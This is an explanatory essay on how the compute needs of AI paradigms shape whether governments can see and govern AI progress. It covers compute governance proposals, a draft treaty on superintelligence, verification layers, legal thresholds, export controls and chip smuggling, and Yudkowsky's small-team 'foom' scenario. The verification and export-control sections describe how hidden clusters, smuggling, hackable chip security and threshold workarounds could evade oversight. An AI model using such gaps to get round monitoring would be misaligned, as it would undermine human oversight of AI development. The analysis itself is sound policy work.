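# Compute intensity and how far AI progress can be seen and governed

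## Compute, paradigms, and what it means to see or govern AI progress

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build, test and run an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The leading systems of the mid-2020s need so much of it that their makers fill very large data centres with specialised chips. Other ways of building AI, if anyone finds them, might need only a good idea and a few computers. This difference matters for public policy because outsiders can count chips and buildings, and a government can withhold them, in ways that are not possible with ideas.

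In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses nuclear weapons to illustrate the underlying problem. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a scenario he calls "easy nukes", in which physics had turned out differently and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right way.

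In Bostrom's telling, the physicist Leo Szilard, who really did conceive of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers the easy method and sees that he must keep it secret. If he does not tell his colleagues why they should stop publishing, few will listen, but if he does, he spreads the knowledge himself. Even if he persuaded the United States to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, some of the expelled physicists would work out the reason, spies and careless employees would leak the secret, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. A ban on the materials would work no better. Bostrom grants that governments could probably find the will for one after explosions had destroyed a few cities. But civilisation cannot do without metal, pieces of glass would lie scattered about for a long time, and some people would have hidden their batteries before the police arrived.

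Actual history went better, and the scarcity of bomb material did more than secrecy to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did, and Bostrom thinks that without its spies it would have needed only another year or two. When he wrote, nine states had nuclear weapons, and no private group is believed ever to have had one. Treaties and anti-proliferation efforts deserve part of the credit, but they were helped by having a scarce material to control.

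Advanced AI could resemble either case. If it takes a vast data centre, then chips are comparable to uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) devotes an appendix to this analogy. If it takes an algorithm and some ordinary machines, the glass and the battery are the better comparison. The uranium analogy has an important limit, because physics largely fixes how much fissile material a bomb needs, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability has been falling every year.

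The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubted that technology is moving toward a scenario like easy nukes, since he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or any similar harm. He also worried that lawmakers who reason from extreme cases make bad law. Bostrom leaves open whether the world is vulnerable in his sense, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is not. Hanson's objection is mainly a reason not to build sweeping surveillance on a mere possibility. How much compute AI needs is a narrower question, and researchers can at least partly measure it.

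### Compute intensity and the uses of compute

Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplications. They describe a training run by its total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

A paradigm is a broad way of building AI. Training large language models on text is one, writing symbolic rules is another, and emulating a brain would be a third. A paradigm's compute intensity is the amount of compute it needs to reach a given capability, so the term means little unless the capability is specified. Compute intensity varies considerably between paradigms. Sastry and colleagues admit in a footnote that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is disproportionately compute-intensive compared with older techniques such as classical planning. They add that their focus on deep learning biases their analysis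 toward the conclusion that compute is important. They defend the focus because deep learning predominates, which is a sound defence as long as that remains true.

Compute intensity also changes over time. As algorithmic efficiency (the capability developers obtain per FLOP) rises, the same capability needs less compute.

Developers spend compute on training, on inference and on research experiments. Training is the long computation that sets a model's internal parameters from data. Inference is the running of the trained model, each time a user asks it something or it takes a step in a task. Experiments are the trial runs by which a company finds out what to train and how. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute in 2025 at roughly half for inference and half for research and training together. (Epoch AI is a non-profit institute that tracks the inputs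 to AI, and most public figures on the subject come from it.)

Within the research half, experiments account for more spending than the final run that produces the released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to final training runs. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. These are shares of spending, and the final run's share of FLOP may be higher because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

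Counting only the final run's compute can therefore mislead. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 overall, including experiments. Denain and Wu add that if most of the spending goes to exploration, a competitor who learns from the leaders which ideas work could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. In theory, then, a paradigm is more compute-intensive for the pioneer than for followers. Their own data are inconclusive, since MiniMax's higher share fits this prediction but Z.ai's share does not.

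### The scale of a frontier training run

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It bases this estimate on the hardware and the length of the run, and rates it as low-precision. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI released that model in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. The Grok 4 figures are based on vague public statements by xAI and could be well off.

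The largest known training run may not be the largest that exists. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a trend that implied a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. No run of that size is publicly known. Companies may have used their extra compute for experiments and inference instead, or they may have stopped disclosing how much they use for training. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether any run will reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, and notes that the exact amount of compute is often proprietary.

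Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, is at the other end of the scale. It has a list price of $1,999 and performs at most 209.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to CodeSOTA's *RTX 5090. Specs, benchmarks, $/hr* (2026), which cites Nvidia's datasheet. At that maximum rate, it would perform about 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in thirty days. The times in the table follow by division.

| Computation | FLOP | Time on one RTX 5090 at peak speed |
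|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090, running for a month | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 30 days |
| GPT-4, final training run | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about 3,200 years |
| GPT-4.5, final training run | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | about 9,700 years |
| Grok 4, final training run | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 76,000 years |

Even these times are too short, because they assume the card runs at peak speed, which no training run sustains. Denain and Wu assume that the main phase of training achieves 15 to 35% of peak speed, which would lengthen the times three- to sevenfold. Regardless of speed, a card with 32 gigabytes of memory could not hold a model of GPT-4's size.

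The gap comes far more from the number of chips than from their quality. An H100 performs a little under five times as many operations per second as the gaming card at the same precision, but the leading companies have enormous numbers of them. Analysts express a company's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) computes this by comparing each chip's theoretical 8-bit operations per second with the H100's 1,979 trillion. By that measure, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Frontier training runs from a few years ago are now small by comparison. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculates that a single site could by then complete over twenty runs of that size in a month.

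### Seeing and governing

Input observability is how well outsiders can see the money, chips, power, buildings and people that go into AI. Capability observability is how well they can see what the resulting systems can do. People often use the first as a proxy for the second, but it is an unreliable one. For example, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model to date, but evaluators did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. An outsider who used inputs to rank the companies by capability would have got the order wrong.

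Conversely, anyone can test a released model while knowing little about how its developer made it. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of several models whose developers disclosed too little about it. When it tried the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish GPT-4's training compute from Grok 4's, but the method can't be used on a system that its developer keeps private.

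Governability is how well a government, or several acting together, can restrict or steer a technology's development if they choose to. A technology can be visible and still be hard to govern. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, are among the most visible forms of AI because their developers announce them and researchers test them within days. Yet copies spread to private machines, and no authority can recall them. Epoch AI expects any capability that appears at the frontier to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. Chips are physical objects, but even so, outsiders may see a breach of controls on them only after it has happened. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports. The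 gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Other forms of control, such as training thresholds, are possible only because outsiders can tell roughly how much compute a training run used. A training threshold is a number of FLOP above which a law imposes duties on a run or forbids it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses 10²⁵. Working from public information in 2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models that it estimated to be above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. If large runs left no trace in hardware, power bills or published details, the threshold would bind only developers who chose to report themselves.

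Compute governance means that governments monitor, allocate or restrict AI through the chips and data centres it depends on. Advocates base their case on compute being detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and on its concentrated supply chain. The value of compute governance depends in part on warning time, the interval between when outsiders could first recognise signs that a capability is coming and when it arrives. These writers are most concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across most intellectual work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed them.

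### Two ideal types

Two pure cases are useful for comparison, though no real paradigm quite matches either. In the first, a data-centre paradigm, the method is widely known but hardware is scarce, so knowing the method does not help a group that cannot get the machines. A developer must order chips years ahead, find a site and secure a power supply, and each step involves other parties who can talk to a government or take orders from it.

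In an insight-driven paradigm, the scarce input is an idea. No number of chips can substitute for it, and once someone has it, a handful of computers is enough. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, for example, estimates that a brain-like AI would need computing power much closer to that of a gaming card than that of a data centre. A government that suspected such a method existed would face something like Szilard's dilemma, because it could hardly tell inspectors what to look for without revealing the method.

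Present-day language models have features of both types, because training them takes a data centre but running them does not always. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, could run open models that matched the best performance of any model 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag may be longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31%, and a Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba that fits on the card scored 71% in July 2025. Controls on large training runs cannot restrict the use of a finished model once people have downloaded it.

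Rising efficiency can also move a paradigm from one type toward the other. Outsiders can watch for a capability through its inputs only while the least compute needed to build a system with that capability exceeds the most that a small group could use without attracting notice. Better algorithms lower the first amount, and cheaper chips raise the second. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year, and that about threefold of this comes from algorithmic efficiency. GPT-4's training run used about 39,000 times the compute that one RTX 5090 can provide in a month. If training efficiency also improved threefold a year, a rate assumed here only for illustration, one such card could train a model as capable as GPT-4 in a month after nine or ten years.

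By then GPT-4 would presumably no longer worry anyone. The concern is a capability that is still dangerous when its C falls below H. Gradual progress leaves some chance to foresee this, but a new paradigm could lower C by the same factor in a single step.

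## The view that AI built on vast data centres can be seen and governed

Sastry and colleagues make the most developed case for governing AI through its hardware. The nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, and they differ considerably over which controls would be desirable. They agree that compute largely determines who can build the most capable systems, and that governments could monitor and restrict it.

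They base the first claim on the historical record. The compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of about 350 million over thirteen years, doubling roughly every six months. The computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips. Developers kept spending because the results kept improving. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute that goes into a language model and its error in predicting text. These laws are poor at predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill, but they gave companies reason to expect that a larger training run would produce a better model. When other groups tried to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, the first to succeed either had a great deal of compute or had received grants from those who did.

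Most regulation deals with how people use a product. The case for governments intervening in AI earlier, during development, is that a finished model needs so little hardware. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Thieves may steal it, and even one copy could do great harm, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen. On this argument, the training run is the last stage at which a government has something large to look for.

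### Four properties of compute

Large-scale compute is detectable. An AI supercomputer contains tens of thousands of chips and can draw as much power as tens of thousands of American households. It fills buildings the size of several football fields, and its owner needs permits and a grid connection. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Satellites can pick out most such buildings, though a determined state might put one underground or inside another industrial site. Finding the building also doesn't reveal what its computers are doing.

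Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds it can keep others from using it. A chip performs only so many operations a second, and its owner can cut off a user by closing an account or unplugging a cable. By contrast, once someone publishes data or an algorithm, anyone can easily copy it, and one person's use doesn't limit another's. In the 1970s, the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

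Chips are also easy to quantify. Inspectors can count them, and each chip model has a known speed, memory and bandwidth, so a regulator can work out how long a cluster would need for a given run. Talent is much harder to measure. Citation counts are a weak guide to what a researcher could build, and civil liberties rightly limit how closely a state may track people.

The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop and which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A government that wants to know where new chips go can therefore start with a handful of factories.

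The authors rate the inputs to AI, and the finished model, on all four properties:

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply-chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

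These ratings are judgements about AI built with deep learning. Sastry and colleagues quote an opposing view from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who wrote in 2023 that nuclear weapons are tangible whereas "the essence of artificial intelligence is conceptual". Kissinger and Allison's objection is sound if AI progress is driven by insight, but much weaker if it requires a data centre.

### From operations to chips, power and money

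A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's, would require about 145,000 H100s to finish in 100 days. This assumes that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40% of its peak speed at 16-bit precision.

1. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second gives 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds of work.
2. A hundred days contain 100 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds.
3. Dividing 1.25 × 10¹² by 8.64 × 10⁶ gives about 145,000 chips.

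The ratios for power and cost come from a real data centre in Nebraska. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (updated September 2026) estimates that it has 199,000 H100-equivalents, 237 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and a capital cost of $9.0 billion.

4. Dividing 237 megawatts by 199,000 gives 1.19 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so 145,000 of them need roughly 170 megawatts.
5. Dividing $9.0 billion by 199,000 gives about $45,000 per H100-equivalent, so 145,000 of them cost roughly $6.5 billion.

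The Omaha site runs Google's TPU chips, so the ratios are only approximate for H100s. The power ratio fits well with Sastry and colleagues' figure of 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip H100 server, which implies about 185 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. Chip generation makes a larger difference. When the first Omaha building opened in April 2024, Epoch AI put it at 40,000 H100-equivalents, 79 megawatts and $3.0 billion. At those ratios, the same run would need about 290 megawatts and $11 billion.

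A developer willing to wait could use a smaller site. Spread over a year, the run needs about 40,000 chips and 47 megawatts. With 10,000 chips it would take four years, and competitors would probably be well ahead by then. A developer can also rent computing capacity. The $6.5 billion buys equipment that lasts for years, whereas Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4's run alone cost $490 million. Someone still has to own the building, but the customer who decides what to train may never appear on a planning application, so advocates of compute governance want cloud companies to report on their customers as well as their buildings.

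### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues sort the possible uses of compute governance into three groups. The first, visibility, means knowing who is developing advanced AI and roughly how capable it may become. Public information already gives a rough idea of which companies and countries have the most compute. Governments could learn more by requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and report very large computing jobs.

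Regulators could also set up an international chip registry. Manufacturers would give each AI chip an identifier, and every seller and reseller would record its transfer in a ledger that auditors could check. An unregistered factory would be hard to build because AI chips are difficult to make. Regulators might also learn something about the work inside a data centre without reading anyone's code. For example, computers that serve a model to users constantly exchange data with the internet, while computers that train one mostly read data stored on site.

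The paper compares the danger of poor visibility to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers pressured American leaders to build more of their own. But it warns that a regulator's file on every large training run would be an exceptionally attractive target for spies.

Allocation means changing who gets compute and for what purpose. Governments already do this when they subsidise supercomputers for universities. They could go further and direct compute toward defensive uses, such as finding software vulnerabilities, so that defences are ready before dangerous capabilities become cheap. A group of countries could pool compute in a joint project, or try to slow overall AI progress. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that many economists would rather give worthy projects money than computing time.

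Enforcement is the use of compute to make people obey rules. A cloud company can do this today by closing a customer's account. Other proposals would build the rule into the hardware. Chips might be limited to connecting with a fixed number of others, which would limit cluster size, or they might stop working unless a regulator periodically renewed a digital licence. Under another scheme, several parties would each have to approve a large run with a cryptographic signature before it could begin. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, likens this scheme to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons, and finds that nobody has built a prototype.

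### A complete regime: the MIRI draft agreement

Taken separately, these measures leave obvious gaps. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) combine them in a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers can make it safe. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they describe the treaty's numbers as best guesses.

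The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. Each member would have a veto. A technical body under the Council would coordinate monitoring. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

The treaty would then ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show the technical body its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and no treaty could withdraw the many that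 developers had already published.

To enforce these limits, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters would keep their chips but might have to move them into a shared building and use them remotely. Each government would submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and update it every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

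Inspectors would track new chips from fabrication through packaging, sale and installation, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could generally sell chips to one another, but sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial. The United States and China would both have to approve every transfer of chip-making equipment, because a country might otherwise join, build up its own factories and then withdraw.

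Inspectors would also check how owners used the registered chips. They could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gave the same result. If they could not rule out prohibited training, the owner would have to switch the chips off. With the Council's approval, members could carry out challenge inspections of suspicious sites. They could respond to violations with measures ranging from sanctions to the disruption of a dangerous project. The treaty would also restrict some AI research, because better algorithms would undermine limits expressed in FLOP.

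The limit of 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, is meant to leave hobbyists alone while making a prohibited training run impractically slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips, running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. At that rate, a training run as large as Grok 4's would take about a thousand years.

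The regime is weaker at finding hidden clusters. The authors think a data centre with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Yet at their assumed speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 12 days, and 100 would pass it in about four months. The regime would therefore be much better at preventing runs of today's frontier size than at enforcing its own limit. How serious this is depends on what a run just above the limit can produce. The authors set the limit below the level at which they expect danger from current algorithms, so a small violation need not be catastrophic, but they expect that margin to disappear as algorithms improve.

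### Six layers of verification

Two rival governments would sign such a treaty only if each could check on the other. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an inspector must confirm that the declared computing was what its owner claimed and complied with the rules, and also that there was no undeclared computing, either inside known data centres or at hidden ones.

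Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, outline six largely independent ways to do this, which they call layers. In principle, each layer could do the whole task alone, so a country that defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip records and signs evidence of the work it has done | Current chips are probably hackable, and owners might have to replace them |
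| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers need to develop the taps and the analysis |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | A cheat might design work to deceive the check |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Success depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
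| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

The layer built into the chip would give inspectors the most direct view. It relies on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for each job, showing which code and data produced a particular model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets an inspector and a developer run a test together without revealing their data to each other. The inspector learns the result without seeing the model, and neither party can alter the test.

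Versions of both features are already on the market. The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing in a pilot safety evaluation with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. A treaty between hostile governments would be a much harder test, because one of them would own the chips and could take them apart in its own laboratories. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies in 2024 alone. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Manufacturers generally cannot repair flaws in the silicon after production, so a serious flaw could require replacing millions of chips.

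Ansari reviewed twenty hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections and export controls are usable now. Classifiers that recognise AI training from outside signals reach 95% accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who is trying to disguise the training. Chip registries need some engineering but no new science. Counters that reliably measure a chip's total FLOP, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and built-in off-switches still require research. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, followed by another four years before enough new chips are in use.

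A treaty signed soon would therefore depend mostly on human inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while the vast majority of other methods need years of work. They think greater access can often make up for missing technology. A secure processor that engineers would attach to existing AI chips to check their work might shorten the wait, and they think one version could be ready for retrofitting in under two years.

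A government that grants such access gives up some of its secrets, because it admits foreign inspectors to its most advanced data centres, perhaps including military ones. Such access also leaves small sites uncovered. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so even all of the layers together would not enforce MIRI's 16-chip limit.

### The thresholds now in law

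Lawmakers have been far more cautious than MIRI. As of late 2026, the compute thresholds in force or about to take effect place duties on developers but do not ban anything. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires the developer to assess and reduce the risk and to report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10²⁶. By the estimates given earlier, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 exceed only the European threshold, while Grok 4 exceeds all three.

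The method of the worked example shows how much hardware a 100-day run at each threshold would need:

| Threshold or run | FLOP | H100s | Power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, approval required | 10²² | 3 | 3 kW | $130,000 |
| MIRI draft, prohibited | 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 MW | $13 million |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3.4 MW | $130 million |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 34 MW | $1.3 billion |
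| Grok 4, for comparison | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 170 MW | $6.5 billion |

A training run at the American states' threshold needs a site that intelligence agencies could probably find. A run at the European threshold needs under 3,000 chips, and in that range Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies could find the site. European regulators therefore depend more on developers to tell the truth, and Ansari finds no independent technical check on the compute figures developers report to them. Developers may also be able to avoid a threshold legally by training an existing model further, copying a larger model's abilities into a smaller one, enlarging a model after its first training run, or giving it more computing time when it answers.

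The United States also briefly had a federal reporting rule. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs and computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari treats it as evidence that governments can administer such reporting, although nobody learned how well it would work against a company determined to mislead.

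### Export controls as a test of excludability

Governments have tested excludability on a large scale only through export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and tightened the rules a year later. The controls cover chips above certain performance levels and much of the equipment for making them, including ASML's most advanced machines. Ansari cites the policy researcher Haydn Belfield, who judged the controls "mostly successful" in limiting the spread of the best chips, despite documented re-exports through third countries.

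Export controls on chips work best at the point of sale, because there are few suppliers. After a sale, officials have to find out whether the buyer has passed the chips on to another country, and the rules give them no technical means of doing so. Restrictions on selling hardware also can't stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips abroad.

Trade records give a rough idea of how many chips are smuggled. Epoch AI found a gap of about $3.2 billion between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade in 2024–25. At a price of $500,000 for sixteen H100s, or about $31,000 each, that would buy roughly 100,000 of them. The true number could be lower, because servers contain other expensive parts, smugglers charge a premium and some of the discrepancy may be innocent. It could also be higher, because Malaysia is only one route.

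Whether the loss of 100,000 chips means the controls have failed depends on their purpose. The number is about 6% of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. If the aim is to keep Chinese developers short of compute, the controls can still work despite leakage on this scale. But it would be disastrous for a treaty like MIRI's, because a single buyer who collected all the chips could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about seven hours at the speed in the worked example, and complete a run of Grok 4's size in less than five months. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's total. Barnett adds that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, which would make it hard to bring them back under supervision in a later treaty.

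Better technology might close part of the gap. A chip could answer a coded challenge from servers at known locations, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay would limit how far away the chip could be. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But the method depends on a secret key stored in the chip, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location.

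The controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips. Scher and colleagues note that the country has an emerging domestic supply chain, and every factory that runs without foreign equipment reduces what the United States can withhold.

### Privacy and concentrated power

A government could use the same tools to watch or silence its critics. A chip register shows officials who owns powerful computers, and workload monitoring could expose trade secrets or personal data. Whoever controls a remote off-switch could shut down a rival's industry. Ansari expects many states to reject such a switch outright, whatever its technical merits.

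Sastry and colleagues accept that badly designed controls could do real damage. As safeguards, they propose that regulators leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, use methods that protect privacy, and periodically review which hardware they control. They also propose restricting compute in advance only where a risk justifies acting before harm occurs, and placing legal and procedural limits on every measure. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also describe a licensing system in which the inspecting side could see each licence granted but not refuse it.

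In response to the charge of authoritarianism, Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse their system, but argue that the present course is worse. They say that if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities, controls sensitive exports and conducts extensive surveillance.

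That comparison will persuade only readers who think that superintelligence is possible fairly soon. Someone who doubts this would be weighing new surveillance powers against a speculative danger, and the existence of other intrusive programmes is a weak reason to add one. The safeguards that Sastry and colleagues propose do not depend on that forecast, and the most important is the exemption for small-scale computing. Few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips, so monitoring only larger clusters leaves nearly everyone alone. But the exemption is safe only while dangerous systems need more compute than it allows. If ordinary consumer computers became sufficient for such systems, governments would have to monitor those computers or give up this form of control. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and say that it would be morally undesirable.

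## The view that a small team could build advanced AI on modest hardware

Some AI researchers expect that people will one day be able to build AI far beyond human ability on ordinary computers. If they are right, chip registers and training thresholds would miss the systems that advocates of compute governance fear most.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued years before large language models existed that a small team could build advanced AI on modest hardware. He worked at MIRI, which has since drafted a treaty based on counting chips.

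### Yudkowsky's basement

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued in a series of blog posts about whether a single AI project could pull ahead of the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects those posts and the transcript of a debate they held in person in 2011. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local jump in capability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions, quotes a passage in which he says that "fast" means weeks or hours, and that the resulting AI could soon deliver advances that would take humans decades.

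The clearest description of such a small group comes from the 2011 debate, in which Yudkowsky said he pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. In his scenario, a programming team much like those then trying to build general AI would acquire some deep new insights, combine them with published research, and work in its basement until it had an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He did not expect a government to get there first, because he thought more staff or computers would not solve the problem. He thought it required very good researchers who were not forced to show results every two years.

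An audience member objected that inventors usually have reasons to release partial results. Yudkowsky answered, to laughter, that he was not planning to have any windows in the basement. His institute intended to keep its most important insights private. An outsider would therefore have seen no unusual inputs or early products.

Yudkowsky guessed that the team would need about ten insights, and was confident that the answer was neither one nor a thousand. He based this on a comparison of what cognitive scientists already understood with what they did not, and admitted that it was one of his more intuitive claims. He had a firmer argument that the brain's design must be fairly simple. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of which he considered junk, and its roughly 30,000 genes have to specify the whole body as well as the brain.

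In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) also considers how much computing such a project would need. Seven billion people, each with 10¹⁴ synapses firing a hundred times a second, perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations a second. Yudkowsky thinks an AI would have to compete with far less than that, because most people are not scientists, few scientists work on any given problem, and many of them duplicate one another's work. Brains are also inefficient at tasks they did not evolve to do. For example, the chess program Deep Rybka played far better than Garry Kasparov on 2.8 billion operations a second. Yudkowsky concludes that "a moderately well-funded project" could probably buy enough computing power to match what humanity applies to the relevant problems.

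That phrase implies a budget, but Yudkowsky does not give a figure. In 2013, then, he expected the successful project to be small compared with an industry, which is a weaker claim than saying that a gaming card would be enough. The chess example doesn't establish how small the project could be, because it shows only that a program can beat a brain at one narrow skill with little computing power, and the scenario requires general ability.

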